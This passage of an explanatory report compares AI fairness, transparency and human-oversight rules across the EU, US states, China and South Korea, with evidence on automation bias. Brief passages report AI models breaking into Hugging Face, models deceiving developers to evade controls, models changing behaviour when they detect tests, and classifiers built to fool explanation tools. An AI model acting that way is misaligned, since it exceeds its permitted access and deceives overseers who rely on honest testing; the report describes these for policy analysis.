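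To find most biases, a company has to know who belongs to which group, so ignoring race makes race bias hard to detect. In its July 2026 amendments, the European Union calls detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest. The permission to use sensitive data for this purpose now extends beyond providers of high-risk systems to companies that build or use any AI system or model, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One example is a risk-scoring tool for public permits, which could in effect shut some groups out of public services. The Commission had wanted to allow such processing wherever it was necessary, but legislators kept the test of strict necessity. Under the new article, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, a provider must also show that other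 data, including synthetic data, would not be enough.

Colorado, by contrast, has retreated from regulating bias directly. Its 2024 AI law would have given developers and users of AI a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, but it will never take effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The AI developer xAI challenged the law in court. The legal news site LawFuel reports that the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side in April 2026, arguing that the law's diversity provisions classified people unconstitutionally. A magistrate judge froze enforcement three days later. The legislature then replaced the law by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and the governor signed the new one on 14 May.

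The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that xAI's case could delay it. The law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. People will have rights to notice, to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to a human review. The law contains no bias test and no duty to prevent discriminatory results. It confirms that existing discrimination law applies to AI, divides fault between developer and user according to their part in the violation, and voids contracts that shift this liability from one to the other.

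This could still help people who suspect discrimination, since they will at least learn that a company used a tool and which one. But a single rejected applicant cannot see a pattern across thousands of applications, and the law does not require anyone to measure it. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. The legislature assumed that enforcement would take an extra 0.4 of a full-time post in the first fiscal year, and set aside $46,190. Illinois has kept an explicit ban. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026).

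### New York City's hiring audits

New York City is unusual in having chosen a measure. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain automated hiring and promotion tools every year, to publish a summary of the results, and to tell candidates about the tool. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

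This is demographic parity expressed as a ratio, with no adjustment for qualifications. If a hiring tool selected people at the rates in the COMPAS-style example above, the ratio would be 0.4, even though the tool was equally precise in both groups. An employer that chose applicants by lottery would get a ratio close to 1. The ratio can therefore show a gap but not its cause. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination. The city law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.4 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

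For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for these documents as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, they searched the websites and recruitment profiles of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city.

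These numbers are very low, but the other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that is exempt. When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouse or restaurant work. The students also could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

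Nearly all of the 386 impact ratios in that study were above 0.8, which seemed reassuring. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected a larger set of 116 audits from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because each audit reports many ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none by sex alone.

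In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, which can greatly affect the results. If the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women also included 50 people of unknown sex, the women's impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53 if all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, and rise to 1.2 if all were women whom it selected. When Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of extreme assumption for each group in turn, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones. Some auditors also used artificial test data, and in at least one case a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores.

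Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women for one job, and 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for another. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is a perfect 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing pooled ratios from those for individual jobs, since American employment standards already apply job by job.

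Official checking has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department relied on complaints, but three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The department has since agreed to most of the recommended changes, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but an employer may prefer that risk to publishing figures that a rejected applicant could use in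 a much larger discrimination claim.

### When correcting bias counts as bias

The US federal government's position partly opposes the EU's. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025, tells agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology that includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Under this definition, some of the changes developers have made to correct bias count as bias. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts this with President Biden's order on AI, which warned that careless use of AI had worsened existing inequities.

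The order's examples are mostly easy cases. One model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its images, which was a factual error regardless of one's views on diversity. A request for a picture of a chief executive is harder because there is no historical person to depict accurately. A developer could copy the mix of people in the training images, match the present share of women among chief executives, or show men and women equally often, as demographic parity suggests. The order's language weighs against equal representation but does not establish which of the other two options is neutral.

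The order also condemns discrimination by race or sex, and its version of fairness favours equal treatment over equal outcomes. That preference was present in American law long before the phrase "woke AI". Equalizing error rates often requires a different cut-off for each group. Since 1991, federal law has banned employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex, so a correction that satisfies one measure of fairness can be illegal.

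The practical conflict with the EU is smaller than the rhetoric suggests, at least for now. The order covers language models that federal agencies buy, with possible exceptions for national security, and says the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market. Sellers can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's instructions or evaluations. Article 10 mainly concerns systems such as hiring and credit tools. A company could probably sell a language model to an American agency and a bias-tested recruitment tool in France without breaking either set of rules.

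### How far governments agree on fairness

The table compares the four approaches on the points that a shared rule would have to settle.

| | Main requirement | Measure of fairness | Maximum gap | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Look for bias in data and reduce it | None named | None | Applies to hiring and credit from December 2027 |
| Colorado | Notice, correction of data and human review | None; existing discrimination law applies | None | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
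| New York City | Annual independent audit and publication | Selection rates by race and sex | None | In force since July 2023 |
| US order on "woke AI" | Agencies buy only truthful, neutral language models | None named | None | Issued in July 2025 |

Fairness has securely reached only the first of the four levels of agreement, the same wording. The four approaches share a narrow definition, under which refusing a qualified person because of race or sex is wrong. They differ on whether unequal results are a problem in themselves and whether a developer should correct them. A city, a state and the federal government within one country have each chosen differently, so the disagreement is not mainly between democracies and their rivals.

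Governments could still agree on a definition of fairness despite the impossibility results. They could, for example, judge hiring tools by selection rates and medical tests by error rates, and publish the largest gap between groups they would accept. No international text does this, and the national institutions that test frontier models mostly leave fairness out of their pre-release checks. Checking hiring tools in a common way would also require records of applicants' race and sex, the tool's decisions and, for error rates, which applicants turned out to be qualified. Employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed, so they cannot calculate error rates for hiring directly, even if a law requires them.

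## Transparency: who must be told what

Transparency is a relation between whoever discloses something, what they disclose, who receives it and what the recipient can do with it. A bank may give its regulator a full technical file on its lending software while a customer whose loan it refuses learns nothing. Governments use the one word for four kinds of duty:

1. Notice: a company tells people that they are dealing with AI, or that AI made what they are looking at, so that they can decide how far to trust it.
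2. Explanation: whoever made a decision gives the person affected the reasons, so that this person can correct a mistake or contest the result.
3. Documentation: the maker of a model or system describes how it works and where it fails, so that buyers can use it properly and regulators can inspect it.
4. Publication: the developer of a frontier model publishes how it manages severe risks and reports serious incidents, so that outsiders can judge its precautions.

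Suppose a woman in France asks her bank for a €10,000 car loan, and the bank refuses. The bank relied on credit-scoring software from a specialist firm, which built it on a general-purpose language model from an American developer. All three companies contributed to the refusal, but she has dealt only with the bank.

### Notice that AI is involved

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers chatbots, generators of synthetic content and systems that read emotions or biometrics, whether or not they count as high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out. Providers of systems meant to interact directly with people must ensure those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must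 disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system analyses their emotions. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility.

A shop whose cameras read customers' faces to choose advertisements must put up a sign, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content. Text is the hardest to mark because copying it strips out any hidden file data. Developers can instead build a statistical pattern into the word choice. Anthropic has published its plan for marking text from its model Claude, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

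China's labelling rules started earlier, on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on AI content that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in the file data identifying the service that made it. Online platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn users when they find one, a duty that Article 50 does not impose. South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or "high-impact" AI, and must label generated content. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government has promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

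Article 50 applies to the woman in France only if she applied through a chatbot, because the scoring software runs in the background and never interacts with her. From December 2027, another article of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive covers part of the gap by requiring lenders to tell the people they refuse if the assessment used automated processing, and to say when they have used it to personalise an offer (Library of Congress, 2023). South Korea lists loan screening as a high-impact use, so the bank would have to tell her about the AI before she applied. These notices don't explain the decision, but without one she might not know to ask for an explanation.

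### An explanation for the person refused

Article 86 of the AI Act appears to fit her case. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, here the bank, must provide these explanations when the decision rests on the output of a system on the Act's high-risk list, which includes credit scoring, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

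Whether Article 86 already applies is unclear. The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the chapter that determines which systems are high-risk but did not change the chapter containing Article 86. As written, the right began on 2 August 2026, but a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. It could also invoke the exemption for systems already on the market by then.

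She may not need Article 86, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that the Consumer Credit Directive already provides it for lending. Under Article 18(8) of the directive, a consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that used automated processing, including the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*, the start date was 20 November 2026. Directives work through national statutes, so her exact right comes from French law. The directive doesn't cover mortgages or business loans, so Article 86 could still matter for those.

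She also has rights under data protection law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two cases in which the EU's Court of Justice strengthened these rights. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that a credit agency's score is an automated decision if a lender relies on it decisively. Otherwise the agency could say it only calculated a number, and the lender could say one of its staff made the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used the customer's data, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough.

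Similar rights exist elsewhere. American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whatever technology they use. China's data protection law lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them. South Korea's AI law provides for an explanation of the main criteria, as far as technically feasible.

### Documentation for buyers and regulators

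The bank can explain only what it understands, and that depends on what the two other companies have told it. Article 53 covers the first of these companies, the model provider. It has applied since August 2025 to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, although providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The provider must prepare technical documentation for the AI Office, publish a summary of the training data, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of most free, open-weight models need only publish the summary and have a copyright policy.

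Article 13 covers the second link, from the scoring firm to the bank. Instructions for a high-risk system must give its accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and information that helps explain its output. This duty starts in December 2027. From then on, the scoring firm and the model developer must also have a written agreement on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply.

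The borrower can see only one of these documents, the public summary of training data, which will not show why the bank refused her. The others can still help her indirectly, because under the amended Act a national equality body can obtain a system's documentation from the authority that supervises it. If she suspects discrimination, she could complain to that body, which could read the documentation and compare her case with others. However, much of the documentation will not exist before the high-risk duties start. The model developer's part may also contain little about lending, because a developer that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of firms is unlikely to have tested it on French loan applicants.

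### Publishing safety practices and incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have begun to. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the main duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and of any part that outside evaluators played. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident that arises in particular ways, such as the model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control.

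Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, mainly covering incidents that kill or injure someone and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The reports are exempt from public-records law. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

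New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. The act is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

In the EU, developers of the most advanced models must give comparable information to the AI Office, which can keep it confidential. 高 reports that after OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, one of the European Parliament's lead members on the AI Act complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

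Elsewhere, publication is mostly voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Company disclosures matter more now that the US centre, the federal body that tests frontier models, has stopped publishing.

This kind of disclosure is almost useless to the refused borrower. A developer can comply fully with SB 53 without ever checking whether its model treats loan applicants fairly. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also leaves out bias and privacy, which the first edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

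### What companies disclose

The best measure of what developers make public is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton have produced since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as data, computing power and energy; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how it was tested; and 36 concern its use and effects. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

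| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Companies disclose least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Most publish test results, but none adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without the skill the test is meant to measure.

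The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and demanded more useful information for several others, so the fall exaggerates any real decline. Two other changes are better evidence that companies are disclosing less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used in training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, although the researchers contacted a somewhat different set of companies. The scores are a year old and cover models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, that newer ones have since replaced.

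The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses. On data, computing power and other resources, business suppliers earned about five times as many points as the rest. One likely reason is that a business customer can ask questions before it signs a contract. The scoring firm in the loan example could choose its model supplier partly on this basis, but the borrower had no say in the choice. None of the 100 indicators covers explanations for people affected by a model's output, so even IBM's score of 95 is little indication of what the borrower would learn.

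### Whether an explanation is true

With a simple scoring formula, the bank could explain its refusal exactly. Suppose it estimated the chance of repayment like this, with income in tens of thousands of euros:

z = 1 + 0.5 × income − 0.8 × missed payments − 0.3 × credit cards

chance of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant with an income of €20,000, one missed payment and four credit cards gets z = 1 + 1 − 0.8 − 1.2 = 0, which means a 50% chance of repayment. If the bank requires 70%, it refuses. If the applicant closes three cards, z rises to 0.9, the chance of repayment becomes 71%, and the bank accepts. Anyone with the formula can confirm the reasons for the refusal.

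A neural network has millions or billions of numbers in place of the four in this formula, and none of them stands for missed payments. The European Commission accepts that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. Companies therefore use separate tools to explain these decisions. One of the best known, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, records how the network scores each one, and fits a simple formula to the results. The bank then explains this simple formula, which only approximates the network.

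The approximation can be badly wrong. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built models that could tell real applications from the altered copies, which tend to look different. The models discriminated on the real applications but not on the copies, so the tools often gave an innocuous factor as the main reason. These models were designed to deceive, but an honest bank's explanation can also miss the factor that mattered. A language model's explanation of its own answer is no more reliable, because the model can give a plausible reason that played no part in the answer.

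Górski replies that the borrower needs a justification more than a description of the network's inner workings. A judge may reach a verdict by intuition, but the written judgment must support it with facts and law that an appeal court can examine. A bank could likewise have to show that the borrower's income and debts justify the refusal under lending rules. This would give her something to contest even if nobody understood the network. But it would not expose a hidden reason for the refusal, because a bank can often find a respectable reason to refuse someone whom its software marked down for her sex or neighbourhood.

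Explanations that predict what would change the result are easier to test. If the bank says that closing three cards would have been enough, an auditor can enter the same application without those three cards and see whether the software approves it. The auditor can also change the applicant's sex, or compare results across thousands of applicants. An auditor can run these tests without understanding the network, but needs access to the software, which the applicant lacks and a regulator may have. The bank could also avoid the problem by using a simple formula. Lenders often prefer algorithms that their own staff can follow, and a strict duty to explain would give them another reason to use one.

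### Trade secrets and attackers

The main reasons for companies to withhold information are that competitors could copy it and attackers could exploit it. In lending, applicants could also use it to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

Trade secrecy is a weak reason for refusing to explain a decision to the person it affects. A borrower who learns the main reasons for one refusal could not use them to reconstruct the software that made the decision. The COMPAS program for predicting reoffending is a simple statistical model. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that anyone with statistical training could assess its reasoning if given access, and that only its maker's claim to secrecy prevents this. In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court let judges keep using COMPAS in sentencing, with written warnings, although the court could not check the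 method itself. The EU's Court of Justice found a better compromise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

The security argument is stronger for frontier models. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could teach someone else to do it. SB 53 therefore lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Outsiders still have to trust the developer's judgement about what to remove. The need for secrecy cannot explain every gap in the transparency index. IBM disclosed far more than its rivals and stayed in business, although its smaller models probably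 give it less to protect.

As Rost points out, a developer could honestly publish every test result and still give a false picture of a model, because recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that this has made reliable testing before release harder.

### Agreement on each kind of transparency

| Kind | Level of agreement | Use to the refused borrower |
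|---|---|---|
| Notice | Same rule, roughly, in the EU, China and South Korea | Little, unless it covers scoring in the background |
| Explanation | Same definition, roughly, in the EU, the United States and China | The most, if someone can check the explanation |
| Documentation | Same wording; detailed duties mainly in the EU | Indirect, through the bank or a regulator |
| Publication | Same wording internationally; nearly the same rule in California and New York | Almost none |

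Governments agree more on transparency than on fairness, and they agree most on labelling, probably because it is cheap and does not require a company to defend any decision. But they have not agreed on a common way to check labels, so a label that meets Chinese rules may not meet European ones. The EU, the United States and China all accept that people should get reasons for automated decisions that seriously affect them, but they differ on which decisions count and how detailed the reasons must be. Most of these rights to an explanation come from data protection and lending law, and the American one is more than forty years older than the OECD principles.

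## Human oversight: when a person in charge makes a difference

Laws and statements of principle use "human oversight" for three arrangements. Under case-by-case approval, a person makes each decision after seeing what the software recommends. Under monitoring, the software acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. Under control of use, a person or an official body decides whether to use the system, for what purposes, and when to withdraw it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes similar roles as being in, on or over "the loop".

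If a bank's scoring software refuses women more often than equally reliable men, a loan officer who approves each case will probably never notice, because they see one applicant at a time. A manager who monitors the software could notice if its reports show refusals by sex, but only someone who controls its use can withdraw it.

### What an overseer needs

A person in charge makes a difference only under certain conditions. A loan officer reviewing software's decisions, for example, needs information about the applicant beyond the software's score, and enough skill to judge the case and recognize the software's weaknesses. The officer also needs time, and reviewing 200 refusals in an eight-hour day leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. Finally, the officer needs the authority to overrule the software without being penalized for it. If the bank blames officers for every bad loan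 they approve against the software's recommendation, but never for a refusal that followed it, most will learn to agree with the software.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, found that policies calling for "meaningful" oversight broadly agree that reviewers should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. None of the policies defines "meaningful" precisely.

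Pressure from an employer can matter as much as formal authority. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues held interviews and workshops with recruitment and banking professionals. When participants' view of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule AI.

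### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The most detailed legal text on human oversight is the European Commission's *Article 14*, which covers high-risk systems. It will apply to hiring and credit from December 2027.

| Clause | Requirement | Possible meaning for loan-scoring software |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | The officer can see the reasons for a score and change the decision |
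| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | The officer looks for discrimination as well as bad loans |
| 14(3) | Measures suit the risk, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | The software firm adds an override function and tells the bank to check a sample of refusals |
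| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect problems | The officer knows that scores are unreliable for recent immigrants |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system | The bank's training includes cases that the software got wrong |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | The officer knows whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of repayment |
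| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | The officer can lend despite a low score |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or stop the system safely | The bank can return to manual decisions |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | None |

The article covers information and authority well. Article 26 adds that the deployer, here the bank, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. That support could include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum. Neither article protects an officer from a manager who dislikes overrides.

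The two-person rule in Article 14(5) would apply to a system that matches faces from a street camera to a watch list. Its value depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, and they err independently, both will confirm only 9%. If the software's suggestion misleads both in the same way, the figure will stay close to 30%. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier face-matching experiments, none of which found that people with AI help were more accurate than the AI alone. The rule also has a large exception for police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match there could lead to an arrest.

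Other texts require much less. The OECD principles offer human oversight only as an example. The passage quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* connects it with misuse and "uses outside of intended purpose", whereas Article 14 also covers a system that works as its maker intended. The Council of Europe's convention does not specify that oversight be human. It separately guarantees procedural safeguards to people whose human rights a system significantly affects, but leaves the details to existing law. South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closer to the EU's rule by requiring businesses to provide for human management and supervision of high-impact systems. That duty took effect nearly two years before Article 14 is due to, but the statute describes it in a single phrase.

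### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for meaningful human involvement. Green's argument against relying on such rules has four steps:

1. Governments allow the use of doubtful algorithms on the condition that a person has the final say.
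2. People cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes.
3. The condition therefore makes a bad system look safe without making it safe.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person at the screen, and those who bought or built the system escape it.

Green's best example of a government relying on a person to make the final decision is the Wisconsin court that let judges use COMPAS risk scores in sentencing. The court approved the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. A score that may never change a sentence is useless, and if it may change one, the court needs evidence that judges can tell good scores from bad ones. The EU AI Act is less open to this criticism because it bans some uses, sets separate requirements for data and accuracy, and aims human oversight particularly at the risks that remain.

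People do sometimes catch mistakes made by automated systems. Green notes, as an exception, that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* adds that people have successfully taken over from self-driving cars in dangerous situations. It proposes that the law require evidence that oversight works in each use. Green also wants such evidence, and would require a public agency to justify using an algorithm at all, test how its staff work with it, publish the results, and get approval from the public or an elected body.

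Green supports the claim about false security with examples, but does not compare places with and without oversight rules. Without such rules, some agencies might abandon a bad algorithm, but others might let it make decisions without human review. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, argues that human oversight also provides accountability and empathy. A borrower may reasonably want to explain a period of illness to a person, even if the bank's decisions become no more accurate. But that benefit disappears if the listener cannot change anything.

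The point about blame is harder to answer. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a black man because of a false face match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators made a serious mistake, but they had not chosen the system. Even perfect reviewers would not settle whether the police should scan faces in public at all, which is a question about control of use.

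### What the experiments found

A 2023 experiment on mammograms is among the clearest demonstrations of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Because the researchers invented the suggestions and made so many of them wrong, the figures may not apply to a real hospital tool.

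Training does not remove the risk that people will follow an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after taking a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received its normal recommendations scored 85% on average, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

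Better information helped in a later trial of 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points. Neither trial had a group without AI, so they do not show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

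*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared experts' judgements of tissue samples before and after they saw AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's answer on whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the sample. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but when they happened, it made the experts' estimates less accurate.

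The largest experiment on discrimination, by Gaudeul and colleagues, involved 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two job or loan applicants 12 times. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. Despite this warning, participants followed it as often as the fair AI, in 55% of cases according to the team's conference summary. Choosing at random would match the advice about half the time, so they were far from copying it blindly. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicants performed, so some may have accepted discrimination that they thought would earn them more.

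People also reject good advice. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it. In the paper's experiment, 236 cadets at the US military academy identified a target, received advice and could then change their answer. The cadets were better at judging when to trust an algorithm than 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task. Military training may explain this, but people who become cadets may also differ from the public in other ways.

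### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. For decisions, as opposed to creative work, that shortfall was 0.27.

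The effect of combining people and AI depended largely on which did better alone. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. When the AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. For example, people in one set of experiments classified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023. AI has improved greatly since then, so it probably now outperforms people on more of these tasks.

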